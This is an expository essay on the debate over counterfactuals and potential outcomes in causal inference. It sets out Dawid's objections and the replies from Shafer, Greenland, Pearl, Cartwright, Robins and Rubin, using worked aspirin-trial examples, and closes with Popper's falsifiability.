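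Probabilities that aren't close to 0 or 1 are different. Suppose a farmer's insecticide raises each neighbour's chance of a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. A common legal argument holds that a third of the colds after spraying are due to the spray, so the chance that any one cold is the farmer's fault is 1 in 3. That is less than "more likely than not", so a neighbour who sues gets nothing. Shafer points out that this argument assumes Nature can sort the colds into those due to the spray and those not. Experience shows only that colds become more frequent, which is practically certain in a large population. He would therefore have the neighbours sue together, and have the farmer pay each of them $30 (10% of $300) whether or not they caught a cold.

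### Where Shafer and Dawid part

Vovk and Shafer (2023), in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, say that Dawid's work inspired much of their own. Shafer and Dawid both want to compare what one can predict under each option before anyone acts. Dawid does this by comparing the circumstances under which a treatment comes about.

Dawid and Shafer disagree about using counterfactuals to answer questions about past outcomes. Dawid accepted this use, and Vovk and Shafer describe his target as the "overuse" of counterfactuals. For Shafer, a question about what would have happened has a definite answer only if Nature could have predicted it.

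Shafer, however, relies on chances for single occasions, such as Nature's 22% chance that Ben recovers, and Dawid should find these suspect because he classes them as metaphysical. Shafer defends them by saying that Nature's probabilities are the limit of what scientists could achieve, and that we test them as a whole system, by whether anyone could get rich betting against them. But he still distinguishes a valid tree from a causal one, even though nobody may ever be able to tell them apart, and under Jeffreys's law we should ignore such distinctions.

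### Greenland's reply

Greenland answered the critics in *Author's response to comments on "Epidemiologic Measures and Policy Formulation"* (2005). He called Dawid a moderate who used devices "isomorphic to counterfactuals", meaning that one could translate them into counterfactuals and back without loss, so that the difference was mostly one of labels and emphasis. He put Shafer among the "more radical counterfactual deniers", who in his view were mostly upset that counterfactual models kept spreading, and he expected Shafer's approach to end in the dustbin with other truly noncounterfactual theories. The causal models that scientists teach and use, he argued, all have translations into counterfactual terms. (He was harder on people who used counterfactuals carelessly, for example by treating the removal of a cause of death as if it were something a health service could do.)

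The point about translation is an argument, unlike the remark about Shafer's feelings, and the headache tree is a fair test of it. Each person in the tree has two probabilities of recovery, one with aspirin and one without. That is a counterfactual model of the kind that gives people chances instead of fixed outcomes, so the tree translates up to this point.

Many counterfactual models with fixed outcomes are consistent with the same tree. Among the people whose headaches were not about to pass, for example, aspirin could harm nobody or could harm up to 20% of the whole population. If Nature could predict every outcome before the choice, the tree would translate exactly into fixed outcomes, and Shafer's theory would be a counterfactual model under another name. The predictive account is therefore distinct only if some of what matters is still undecided when the person chooses.

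Greenland's forecast of the dustbin has proved only partly right. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020) credits Shafer with the first treatment of causality based on probability trees, but describes the literature on them as limited. The paper also contributes a method for computing counterfactuals in a tree, which Shafer left out on purpose.

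## Pearl's defence: counterfactuals as the content of scientific laws

Greenland defended counterfactuals by arguing that other causal models translate into them. Pearl went further in *Comment*, his reply to Dawid's 2000 paper, arguing that counterfactuals have as much empirical content as the laws of science, and that those laws are built on them. If he was right, scientists routinely test counterfactuals.

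### Currents that nobody applied

Under Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor equals the current times a fixed resistance (V = IR). Suppose a technician measures a current of 2 amps and a voltage of 10 volts. The resistance is then 5 ohms, so if the current had been 3 amps, the voltage would have been 15 volts. Nobody can pass 2 amps and 3 amps through the same resistor at the same moment, just as nobody can both take an aspirin and go without it. But the technician can turn the current up to 3 amps a minute later and read the voltmeter, and a reading of 12 volts would count against the law. Pearl concluded that scientists can test a law even though they can never observe both currents at once.

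A year earlier, in *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, Pearl had written the law in two forms. The predictive form is that if the current is 3 amps at some later time, the voltage will be 15 volts, other things being equal. The counterfactual form is that if the current had been 3 amps at the time of the measurement, the voltage would have been 15 volts. Pearl regarded the second as shorthand for the first. Anyone who makes the prediction has to list what must stay the same, such as the temperature and the equipment (but not the voltmeter reading). Anyone who states the counterfactual can leave out the list, because it refers to the conditions at the time of the measurement.

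Pearl noted that a counterfactual translates into a prediction only if the background conditions, as well as the law, are the same when someone tests it. Suppose you bet a dollar on heads and win. "If I had bet tails, I would have lost" seems true, but the matching prediction is "If I bet tails next time, I will lose", and nobody should believe that, because the next toss may land differently. Pearl accepted that the counterfactual is of little use for prediction here, but he thought it still conveyed that the bookmaker pays out by a consistent rule, which would interest a state inspector or a player who planned to cheat.

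So Ohm's law is a good guide to counterfactuals about things that respond the same way each time, as resistors very nearly do but people with headaches may not.

### Four response types

A structural model has one equation for each variable that it explains. Each equation represents one mechanism, separate from the others. The model of the aspirin trial needs only one equation:

y = f(x, u)

Here f is a fixed function, x is 1 if the person takes aspirin and 0 if not, and y is 1 if the person recovers and 0 if not. The letter u stands for everything else that might influence the headache. Once we fix u, y depends only on x. Since x and y can each take two values, only four functions could connect them.

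| Function | Y0 (no aspirin) | Y1 (aspirin) | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | 0 | Recovers neither way |
| y = x | 0 | 1 | Helped |
| y = 1 − x | 1 | 0 | Harmed |
| y = 1 | 1 | 1 | Recovers either way |

There may be thousands of background factors, but together they can only determine which of these four functions applies. A probability distribution over u therefore gives each function a probability, which yields a joint distribution of Y0 and Y1. Pearl pointed out that he had started with real influences on the headache and arrived at the pairs that Dawid called metaphysical.

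Dawid had also called the pairs fatalistic, because they seem to settle a person's response before anyone applies a treatment. Pearl admitted that the model looks "horridly fatalistic" if u is simply the identity of a person, who then seems doomed to react in a certain way. But he defined u as all the conditions that might affect the reaction, whether they operate before or after the treatment. If a noise wakes the person twenty minutes after they take the tablet and the headache comes back, the noise is part of u, so the recovery need not be settled when the person decides whether to take the tablet.

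Pearl compared this model to the physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace's view of nature, in which the laws are deterministic and events look random only because we don't know all the conditions. He argued that only quantum phenomena might conflict with such a model. He also argued that Dawid disliked it because it was foreign to standard statistical methods, and that those methods had a poor record on causation.

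Pearl's reply removes the fatalism, but it still needs the assumption that u would have been the same if the person had decided differently. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) still held that researchers can derive every counterfactual from these models because of their functional form. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2022) answered that such models are unnecessary for predicting the effects of interventions and hopelessly ambiguous about counterfactuals. He asked why the background variables, and only those, must be the same across parallel worlds, and said he knew of no application in which anyone had justified this.

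A structural model does answer every counterfactual question, as Pearl claimed. But aspirin harms nobody under Model A and 30% of people under Model B, and both are structural models of this kind, with different probabilities for u. The equation y = f(x, u) gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### Testable questions and untestable terms

Pearl next distinguished two kinds of empiricist. A *pragmatic empiricist* insists on asking questions that observations can answer, but lets researchers use any convenient theory. A *dogmatic empiricist* also requires every term in the theory to be testable. Pearl joked that a strict dogmatist would have to give up negative numbers, since nobody observes a negative quantity in isolation. He placed Dawid in the dogmatic camp because Dawid's 2000 paper asked that the analysis "involve only terms subject to empirical scrutiny", and he compared this requirement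 to banning division to protect people from dividing by zero.

Pearl supported the pragmatic side of his defence with historical examples. Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky more accurately than their Greek rivals, but had no picture of what lay behind the predictions. The Greeks speculated wildly, imagining for example that the stars were small holes in tubes of fire. Pearl credited this habit with prompting Eratosthenes to measure the size of the earth. Likewise, physicists asked about the properties of electrons when nobody could observe them. Pearl called the method "speculate-test-reject" and described it as his understanding of Popper's empiricism.

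The history supports Pearl's claim that scientists should be free to speculate, but it does not quite answer Dawid's objection. The size of the earth and the properties of electrons could not be measured until someone found a way to do it. In Dawid's grading, claims about them were potentially physical. He graded claims about Y0 and Y1 for one person on one occasion differently because he thought no future experiment could test them.

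The label "dogmatic" also does not fit everything Dawid wrote. By 2004 he accepted unobservable terms as tools, provided that the conclusions were about observable quantities, which is close to Pearl's pragmatic empiricism. The remaining dispute is whether certain conclusions are testable, such as those about the share of recoveries that aspirin caused.

Pearl also suggested how statisticians who distrust determinism might use the four types. A person's chances of recovery without and with aspirin can be drawn as a point in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. The four types are the corners, where each chance is 0 or 1. Pearl proposed treating these deterministic cases as limits of ordinary probability models, much as mathematicians treat irrational numbers as limits of rational ones. He and a colleague had found bounds on a treatment's average effect in trials where some patients don't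 follow their assigned treatment. Dawid accepted the results as sound, and Pearl noted that the populations at those bounds were made up of deterministic people.

In this picture, the aspirin trial fixes one point, (0.3, 0.6), and Models A and B are two ways of writing that point as a weighted average of the corners. This justifies using the types for calculation, but not the claim that aspirin harms 10% of people, which implies that 10% of real patients are at one of the corners.

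### If the conclusions matter, are they testable?

Pearl replied that Dawid's warning about uncheckable assumptions was partly inaccurate, since comparing trial data with observational data can refute ignorability and monotonicity. He also argued that the warning fails in any case. If the conclusions have no practical consequences, the warning is empty because relying on bad assumptions does no harm. If they do, those consequences make the assumptions testable, so the warning contradicts itself.

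The second half of this argument is the weak one. A doctor who refuses to prescribe anything that harms some patients will give aspirin under Model A but not under Model B, so the choice of model determines whether 60% or 30% of the patients recover. But the results cannot show whether the doctor chose the right model, because both models predict the same recovery rates with and without aspirin. Pearl proposed to use "the correctness of those decisions as a test", which works only if someone can tell whether a decision was correct.

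Pearl could reply that the doctor should not care about a harm that never shows up in the recovery rates. That reply would be reasonable, but it is very close to Jeffreys's law, the principle of Dawid's that Pearl was criticising.

Pearl maintained, in a discussion with the computer scientists Tom Costello and John McCarthy about their paper *Useful Counterfactuals*, that all true counterfactuals are useful, since we can put any scientific law in counterfactual form. Costello and McCarthy disagreed in the paper. They counted a counterfactual as useful if believing it can affect behaviour, and added that useful ones also have non-counterfactual consequences. In their example, a driver overtakes near the top of a hill and learns that there would have been a head-on collision if another car had been coming. It follows that overtaking there is unsafe, which is not a counterfactual claim.

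The doctor's case shows that a claim can affect decisions without improving predictions. "Aspirin harms 30% of people" changes what the doctor does, but once we know the two recovery rates, it doesn't help us predict what will happen to patients who each get one treatment for one headache. Pearl's argument needs counterfactual claims to improve predictions, and it assumes that they do so if they affect decisions.

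Pearl thought Dawid's wording of Jeffreys's law was almost a tautology, because if two inferences differ in a way that matters, whatever reveals the difference will also distinguish the models. He suggested that Dawid had meant something more useful, that models that *past* observations cannot distinguish should lead to the same inferences about *future* observations, possibly under new experimental conditions.

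Pearl was happy to accept this requirement, called identifiability. If our data come only from people who chose their own treatment, for example, we should ask for the average effect only when every model that fits the data gives the same figure, which a randomised trial could later check. Pearl applied the same requirement to the share of recoveries that aspirin caused. A trial that treats each person once does not determine that share, but he thought a trial that follows the same people through several headaches could reveal it.

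Pearl's version of the law does not cover the models that troubled Dawid most, those that even future observations could not distinguish. Whether Models A and B are among them depends on whether Pearl's repeated trial works.

### The same patients at the next headache

Pearl treated "my headache has gone because I took aspirin" as shorthand for a prediction that aspirin will also help with this person's next headache. He proposed testing such claims by monitoring how the same people react to aspirin over time. He did not work through any figures, but Models A and B provide them.

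Of every 100 people who took aspirin in the trial, 60 recovered. Suppose that researchers withhold aspirin from those 60 at their next headache, and that each person's type stays the same. Under Model A, aspirin helped 30 of them and the other 30 would have recovered either way, so 50% now recover. Under Model B, aspirin helped all 60, so none recover.

A third possibility is that people do not have types, and at every headache everyone has a 30% chance of recovery without aspirin and a 60% chance with it. Then the 60 recovered earlier by luck, and 30% of them recover without aspirin. To tell stable types from chance, the researchers can give aspirin again to a random half of the people who recovered with it. All of them recover again if types are stable, but only 60% do if recovery is due to chance.

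| What people are like | Recover next time without aspirin | Recover next time with aspirin | Benefit from aspirin next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, same type at every headache | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Model B, same type at every headache | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Everyone has the same chances at every headache | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Model A or Model B, new type drawn at each headache | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

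The first two rows are a success for Pearl. Dawid had written that models like these could never be distinguished. That is true of trials that treat each person once, but if types are stable, a trial of repeated headaches easily distinguishes Model A from Model B. Pearl's own test was to check whether people who had done well on aspirin once were more likely than average to benefit from it again. Under either model with stable types they are, since the average benefit is 30 points.

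In the last row, each person gets a new type at every headache, with the probabilities of Model A or Model B. Aspirin might help Ann on Monday and make no difference to her on Friday. The results are the same for Model A, Model B and pure chance. If researchers observed 30% and 60%, they would learn that responses do not persist from one headache to the next, but they would still not know whether aspirin harms nobody or 30% of people on a given occasion. The repeated trial therefore tests whether responses are stable over time. It gives information about the pair Y0 and Y1 on a single occasion only to the extent that responses are stable.

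Real patients probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of the people recover from 50% of their headaches without aspirin and 90% with it, while the other half recover from 10% without it and 30% with it. The averages are 30% and 60%, as in the trial. Among those who recovered with aspirin, three quarters belong to the first group, so 40% would recover next time without aspirin and 75% with it. If researchers followed people through enough headaches to tell the two groups apart, they could apply the usual limits within each group. They could then conclude that aspirin harms at most 10% of people on any occasion, compared with the limit of 30% from the original trial, but they still couldn't determine the exact figure.

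Pearl acknowledged that his test assumes that a person's characteristics do not change over time, and called this assumption "testable in principle". Holland counted such assumptions as untestable. Both are partly right. Researchers can test whether a person responds to aspirin in the same way every time, but the outcome without aspirin on an occasion when the person took it must always be inferred from other occasions. The 15 volts that the technician did not measure is inferred in the same way. Anyone who accepts the inference for the resistor should accept it for a patient whose headaches are equally regular.

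However, this test is in tension with Pearl's answer to the charge of fatalism. To avoid fatalism, he included in u every condition that affects a particular headache, even events after the tablet. Many of those conditions will be different for the next headache. But the test works only if u stays the same, or at least keeps selecting the same function. This is most plausible if the response depends on lasting traits of the person, which is the picture Pearl had agreed looks fatalistic.

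### Cartwright's objection to the precise incision

To answer a counterfactual question with a structural model, we have to represent the supposed change in the model. Pearl's example in *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* is an execution. If the court orders it, the captain signals. Two riflemen, A and B, shoot if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies if either of them shoots. The prisoner is dead, and the question is whether he would have died if A had not shot.

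Pearl's method has three steps. In the first, *abduction*, we use the facts to infer the background conditions. The prisoner is dead, so the court must have given the order. In the second, *action*, we delete the equation that makes A obey the captain and set A to "does not shoot". In the third, *prediction*, we solve the remaining equations. The captain still signals and B still shoots, so the prisoner would have died anyway.

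The same steps work with probabilities. Suppose that the court orders an execution half the time and that A, whatever the court decides, has a 10% chance of firing out of nervousness. The prisoner then dies in 55% of cases, including 5% in which the court gave no order. Given that he is dead, there is a 1 in 11 chance that he would have lived if A had not fired.

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright objected to the second step. In *Counterfactuals in Economics*, she described it as "a precise incision" that changes one thing and nothing else except what follows causally from it. Policy planners want to know what would happen if a policy were really put in place, and she wrote that the one thing we can usually be sure of is that this will not happen by a precise incision. Pearl had argued that counterfactuals would be ambiguous without a single rule for how the change comes about. Cartwright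 replied that his rule would remove the ambiguity, but that this doesn't show it is the right rule or that such changes are always possible.

Cartwright used a well-known example to show why it matters how a change comes about. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. How a woman's risk of thrombosis would change if she became pregnant depends on whether she did so because she stopped taking the pill or because she had more sex while still taking it. Cartwright calls a question *implementation-specific* if it includes how the change comes about, and *implementation-neutral* if it is about what would happen however the change came about. Many implementation-neutral questions have no answer.

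The same goes for the aspirin trial. "She would have recovered without aspirin" might refer to a case where the packet was empty, a doctor refused her the tablet, or she never thought of taking one. If being refused a tablet makes headaches worse, whether she would have recovered depends on which case we mean. Researchers could in principle try each of them on patients. But if we mean that a perfect intervention removed the aspirin and left everything else alone, there may be no way to test the claim.

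*Hunting Causes with Cartwright* (Pearl, 2007) replied to a version of the objection in Cartwright's book of that year. Pearl said that the incision is a symbolic operation on the equations and implies nothing about what experimenters can do. He wrote that no legal or educational measure can stop people smoking, but governments can restrict cigarette advertising. Scientists can still define the effect of smoking on cancer, and they can sometimes infer it from experiments on things they can change. He would calculate the effect of a messy real policy by breaking it down into ideal incisions.

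Cartwright had also argued that many mechanisms cannot be altered one at a time. In a carburettor, for example, several causal laws depend on the shape of the same chamber, so an engineer who changes one law changes the others. Pearl answered with two falling objects that both accelerate at the same rate, g, because of gravity. We can't change g for one object alone, but we can catch that object, which makes its acceleration zero while the other keeps falling. In the same way, an engineer could fix the flow of gas with a regulator without changing the chamber.

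The example of the falling objects shows that an intervention can override a mechanism without altering it, which weakens this part of Cartwright's objection. Her point about testing is stronger. Pearl conceded that whether an ideal quantity corresponds to any change we could physically make is a separate question, which we can address only when we have a formal description of the available interventions. A researcher who tests an ideal counterfactual with a real experiment therefore also relies on assumptions about how the experiment relates to the ideal, and if the prediction fails, those assumptions may be wrong.

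One of Pearl's rules makes his models easier to refute. The rule, which he proved holds in any structural model, is that forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Cartwright considered this plainly false of many real policies. Naftali Weinberger's *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks* (2022) discusses a similar case, a job programme that helps volunteers but not people who resent being forced to take part. Weinberger says that Pearl would reject any model of such a case that implies the programme helps the people who were forced. Researchers could test whether compulsion matters by asking people if they intend to join, then compelling a random half of those who say yes and leaving the rest free to join or not. If the compelled half gained less, a model that treats voluntary and forced participation as the same cause would be wrong.

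## Robins, Greenland and Rubin: counterfactuals as working tools

Pearl defended counterfactuals with a theory of what scientific laws are. Researchers who estimate the effects of drugs and habits defended them more simply, saying that they need counterfactuals to state what they are estimating. James Robins and Sander Greenland made this case in the comment printed directly after Pearl's. They objected that Dawid had concentrated on randomised experiments in which everybody takes the assigned treatment. They thought this had led him to conclude wrongly that decision analysis without counterfactuals was "completely satisfactory" for inferring the effects of causes. In Höfler's summary, their main point is that probabilistic causal inference from observational studies, where nobody assigns the treatment at random, requires counterfactuals. Researchers who avoid them may have to make other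 assumptions that the data cannot settle.

### When some people leave the tablet in the packet

So far, everyone in the aspirin trial has followed instructions. Suppose instead that 20% of the aspirin group never take the tablet. Half of these people recover anyway, as do 60% of those who take it, so 58% of the whole group recover. In the other group nobody takes aspirin, and 30% recover. "The effect of aspirin" could now mean several things.

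| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the effect of giving someone a tablet, whether or not they take it? | 28 points |
| What is the average effect of taking it, over everyone? | 18 to 38 points |
| What is the average effect of taking it, among people who take a tablet if they get one? | 35 points |

The 28 points come directly from comparing the two groups (58% − 30%). To get the average effect over everyone, we need the recovery rate if everyone took aspirin. Of every 100 people in the aspirin group, 48 take the tablet and recover, but we don't know how many of the 20 who didn't take it would have recovered if they had. The rate could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 68%, compared with 30% without aspirin.

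Because a coin decided the groups, about 20% of the other group would also have left the tablet in the packet. Half of such people recover without aspirin, so they account for 10 of the 30 recoveries in every 100 people. The other 20 recoveries are among the 80 people who would have taken the tablet. Their recovery rate is therefore 25%, which is 35 points below the 60% rate with aspirin. This assumes that receiving a packet does not in itself affect a headache.

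A researcher who compares the people who took the tablet (60%) with the other group (30%) gets a difference of 30 points, which answers none of the three questions. With potential outcomes, researchers can state exactly which question each number answers. The 35-point figure could also be refuted, even though nobody can identify the people in the untreated group who would have taken the tablet. Researchers could find out beforehand who is willing to take it, toss a coin only for them, and see whether 25% recover without the tablet and 60% with it.

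In many observational studies there is no coin at all, and sometimes there is only one unit. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, asked how Yugoslavia's revocation of Kosovo's autonomy, which he dated to 1988, affected the death rate there in 1999. Researchers know roughly how many people died in 1999, but not how many would have died if Kosovo had kept its autonomy. If they use the 1988 death rate as a substitute, the error is:

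(1999 rate − 1988 rate) − (1999 rate − Y0) = Y0 − 1988 rate

Here Y0 is the death rate that Kosovo would have had in 1999 if it had kept its autonomy. Nobody can observe this error, because it contains Y0. But researchers can see from the formula that they should look for anything that would have changed the death rate between 1988 and 1999 anyway, such as an ageing population, and adjust the 1988 figure for it.

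Robins and Greenland also used an approach they called "all causes". According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), it treats a deterministic outcome as Pearl does, as a function of the treatment and everything else that matters, and Robins and Greenland noted that it resembles Dawid's proposal. When the outcome is still partly random given all the causes, the approach amounts to assuming that Y0 and Y1 are independent given those causes. That assumption would determine what share of people aspirin harms (12%, if everyone in the original trial were alike in every cause). But nobody has a complete list of causes, and Dawid's objection applies fully to the independence assumption.

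### How did they get thin?

Critics often complain that counterfactuals are vague. Robins and Greenland replied that a counterfactual is vague when the causal question behind it is vague, and that trying to write the counterfactual down shows where the question needs to be more precise. Robins and Weissman illustrated this with obesity in 2016.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 obese people die within ten years. The number who would have died if they had been slim depends on how they would have become slim. To use invented figures, 70 might have died if they had exercised, 100 if they had had liposuction, and 130 if they had lost the weight through illness. The last figure is plausible, since *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2017) quotes a finding that unintentional or ill-defined weight loss was associated with an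 excess risk of 22 to 39%. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman concluded that the outcome under a body mass index of 20 is "too vague a concept" if we do not know how each person reached that weight.

A researcher who avoids counterfactuals and reports that obesity "causes" so many deaths has the same problem, but it is harder to see.

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, objected that this precision excludes too much. If obesity, high blood pressure and being male no longer count as causes, they argued, epidemiologists can study only interventions, which would be a departure from successful past practice. Daniel and colleagues replied that the hypothetical intervention should be specific, but that nobody has to be able to carry it out. They added that, if the other assumptions hold, an ordinary comparison of obese and slim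 people can still estimate a causal effect, namely the effect of a mixed intervention that changes many things related to obesity at once.

Suppose that in the invented example four fifths of the slim people are slim because they exercise and one fifth because they have been ill. Then 82 of every 1,000 slim people die, 18 fewer than among the obese. This difference is real, but an exercise programme that worked would prevent 30 deaths per 1,000. Daniel and colleagues accept that such mixed effects have limited value for immediate policy, but still consider them relevant to scientific understanding.

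Pearl disagreed with the premise, holding in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that counterfactuals are defined independently of the interventions that might bring them about. Dawid, however, co-wrote *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (Zoh, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which criticizes obesity researchers for regularly conflating different meanings of "cause". On this point he is close to Robins and Greenland.

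Making the question more precise also makes the answer testable. A failed exercise trial counts against the claim that fewer people would have died if they had exercised, but someone who claims only that fewer would have died if they had been slim can reply that they meant another way of becoming slim. This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness and to much of Cartwright's worry about how a change comes about, but it does not answer Dawid's objection. "Takes one aspirin tablet now" is about as precise as a treatment can be, and the results of an aspirin trial still fit both Model A and Model B.

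### Removing a cause of death

Greenland wrote that Dawid's concerns about counterfactuals seemed reserved compared with the way speakers had misused them at a conference that led to a World Health Organization volume. Greenland, who wrote *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* for the volume, later described the conference as "a festival of counterfactual abuse". Speakers had talked about removing a cause of death as if that were an intervention.

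His example is a man who smoked heavily all his life, developed lung cancer at 51 and died of it at 54. How long he would have lived without the lung cancer depends on how it was prevented or cured. If he had never started smoking, he might have lived much longer, because he would also have been less likely to die of heart disease. If an unusually good chemotherapy had cured the cancer, he might have died of a heart attack soon afterwards, because smoking had already damaged his arteries.

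Standard methods for projecting the gains in life expectancy from eliminating a cause of death assume that people saved from it would then face the same risks as people who never had the disease. Greenland saw little reason to believe this and often good reason to doubt it. For example, smokers who escape lung cancer may have better DNA repair, which would also protect them against other cancers. He warned that governments might spend money on common diseases they could do little about when they could do more good elsewhere. He therefore wanted counterfactuals tied to actions someone could take, such as anti-smoking campaigns, with rare exceptions such as the eradication of smallpox.

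Daniel and colleagues are less strict. They defend a study of how many deaths in intensive care could have been avoided if no patient had caught an infection in hospital, even though no feasible measure would prevent every infection. They say the study helps show how harmful the infections are. Greenland's objection would apply if a hospital used the result to predict the effect of a hygiene programme, since the programme would probably do more than prevent infections.

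### Outcomes and assignments

Rubin's main contribution was to separate the table of potential outcomes from the *assignment mechanism*, two things researchers had usually not distinguished. The table contains a Y0 and a Y1 for every person, along with whatever else researchers know about that person. The assignment mechanism is the rule, possibly involving chance, that determines who gets which treatment. Liu (2008), in *A Review of Causal Inference*, writes it as the probability of each possible assignment given the recorded characteristics and the potential outcomes.

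Researchers can then say precisely how an assignment might mislead them. If a doctor gives aspirin according to the recorded severity of the headache, the assignment is *unconfounded*, because it depends only on recorded characteristics. If a doctor gives aspirin more often after seeing earlier patients recover on it, the assignment also depends on outcomes, but only observed ones. Rubin calls both assignments *ignorable*, which is a broader use of the word than the definition given earlier, where assignment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes. If patients take aspirin because they can tell that a headache will not pass by itself, and nobody records this, the assignment depends on missing outcomes and is not ignorable.

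Parts of this can be checked. A person's *propensity score* is the probability that they receive the treatment, given their recorded characteristics. Among people with the same score, those characteristics should be equally common in the treated and untreated groups. If severe headaches are more common among aspirin takers than among non-takers with the same score, the researcher has the score wrong. But this comparison cannot show whether the assignment also depended on something unrecorded. Researchers can only work out how much their answer would change if it did.

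The separation also makes an exact test possible. Suppose eight people have headaches, a researcher randomly chooses four to take aspirin, and those four recover while the others do not. If aspirin made no difference to any of them, the same four people would have recovered whoever took it. There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight, and only one picks exactly the four who were going to recover, so the probability of this result under that hypothesis is 1 in 70. The calculation uses the hypothesis to fill in every missing outcome and the assignment mechanism to obtain the probabilities. This was Fisher's test, and Dawid replied that the data test only a weaker claim.

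Rubin and Holland used the same separation to explain *Lord's paradox*, a puzzle that Frederic Lord published in 1967. A university wants to know whether its dining-hall diet affects the weight of men and women differently. Men average 180 pounds in both September and June, and women average 130. One statistician sees no average change in either group and concludes that the diet affected neither. Another compares men and women who had the same weight in September, finds that the men weigh more in June, and concludes that the diet adds more weight to men.

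Every student ate the diet, so the data contain no values of Y0, a student's June weight without the diet, and the two statisticians make different assumptions about it. The first assumes that without the diet every student would have weighed the same in June as in September. Men outweighed women by an average of 50 pounds in both months, so on this assumption the diet's average effect on men and women differs by 50 − 50 = 0 pounds. The second assumes that without the diet, an extra pound in September would have meant the same extra weight in June as it did with the diet. If that was 0.8 pounds, the diet's average effect on men exceeds its effect on women by 50 − 0.8 × 50 = 10 pounds.

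The students' weights are not enough to choose between these assumptions, but the university could test them by giving some students a different diet the following year. Here the model helps identify a gap in the study's design that this change would fill.

### The other commentators and Dawid's rejoinder

According to Höfler, Rubin commented on Dawid's paper that it is not always necessary to model the joint distribution of Y0 and Y1. This partly concedes Dawid's point, since it means that much good work with potential outcomes does not need the pairing of the two outcomes that he called metaphysical. Cox thought Dawid's question was too general. Researchers can establish a causal effect without knowing its mechanism, and Cox, like Pearl, held that parts of the counterfactual approach were at least indirectly testable. Larry Wasserman thought that whether data can determine a quantity matters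 in every kind of statistical model, and that a useful idea should not be given up because they sometimes cannot.

George Casella and Stephen Schwartz attacked the philosophy they saw behind Dawid's objection, logical positivism, which held that a meaningful claim must be either true by logic or checkable by observation. They called this philosophy "too rigid and technically unworkable" and noted that philosophers had abandoned it. They also said that every scientific investigation has to aggregate over different individuals. Dawid answered that he hoped people would judge his arguments on their merits, whatever was in fashion. His reply is fair. The charge of positivism is also slightly off target, because Dawid called the disputed claims metaphysical, and a metaphysical claim can still be meaningful.

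Dawid's rejoinder to the argument from use was blunter. Even Shafer had allowed that researchers might use counterfactual variables for mathematical convenience, but Dawid did not think the counterfactual approach had so far provided any such advantage. Pearl had suggested using mathematics to filter out the untestable questions. Dawid thought it was "all too easy" to draw conclusions that depended on arbitrary choices, and he preferred models in which nobody could ask untestable questions. He was still developing that alternative and had presented it only for controlled experiments, a limitation that Robins and Greenland had criticised.

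### What success is evidence for

Counterfactual models have been useful. Daniel and colleagues credit them with better methods for treatments that change over time, for example when a patient's condition affects the next dose and the dose affects the patient's condition. Pearl remarked that statisticians could have derived propensity scores and several other results without counterfactuals but had not. This is a strong argument against banning the notation, but a weaker argument that everything in the notation describes the world, since a way of thinking can help people find results that do not depend on it.

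*The Logic of Counterfactuals* develops a more ambitious argument before siding with the critic. Scientists often accept an assumption because a successful theory needs it. Rubin's model led to work by Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist that won a Nobel Prize in 2021, and its assumption that there is always a definite answer to what would have happened has remained central to it despite Dawid's challenge.

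The difficulty is in the word "needs". Suppose a health service uses the aspirin trial to predict that recoveries will rise from 30% to 60% if everyone with a headache takes a tablet, and recoveries do rise to 60%. This supports consistency and ignorability, because the prediction could have failed if either were false. It doesn't support Model A over Model B, or even the assumption that each person had a definite Y0, because a model containing only chances of recovery would have made the same prediction. The same is true of the 35-point effect among people who take a tablet if they get one. A trial in willing people could confirm this figure, but only as a difference between two recovery rates, not as a fact about each person's pair of outcomes.

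Success of this kind does not support Daniel and colleagues' defence of certain measures of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They grant that no randomised experiment, even in principle, could estimate these measures using only assumptions that its design guarantees. They think the measures are still worth studying because the questions are important, but a question can be important even if no data will answer it.

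Dawid later told Vovk and Shafer that researchers can tackle some problems with or without counterfactuals and get essentially identical answers, though with different interpretations. For those problems the choice is largely a matter of convenience, and the evidence from practice favours counterfactuals.

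## What falsifiability asks of a causal model

Dawid and Pearl both appeal to Karl Popper. Dawid does so when he calls claims metaphysical, and Pearl does so when he recommends Popper's speculate-test-reject method. They reach opposite conclusions about potential outcomes, and Popper's views partly support each of them.

### What a theory forbids

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, looked for a rule that would separate the empirical sciences from logic, mathematics and metaphysics, which he called the problem of *demarcation*. When the book first appeared, in German in 1934, the philosophers known as logical positivists held that a statement has meaning only if observation could verify it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, this standard makes claims about the fundamental nature of causation meaningless. Popper objected that it would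 make the laws of physics meaningless too, because a law covers every case there will ever be and nobody can check them all.

A single black swan disproves the law that all swans are white, though a million white swans would not prove it. Popper therefore proposed counting a theory as scientific if some possible observation would refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" passes this test, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" fails because it fits any weather. A theory that rules out more possible observations is more informative.

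Popper called the statements that can refute a theory *basic statements*. A basic statement, such as "There is a black swan on this lake now", reports that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, and other people must be able to check it. Basic statements are not certain. Anyone who suspects that the swan is painted can test further, and scientists stop testing when they agree that the statement is good enough for now.

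"Ann took a tablet at noon and had no headache at one" is a basic statement. Adding "and she would still have had the headache without the tablet" makes it no longer basic, because the addition does not report an event at any place or time. So the claim that aspirin helped or harmed someone is not a basic statement.

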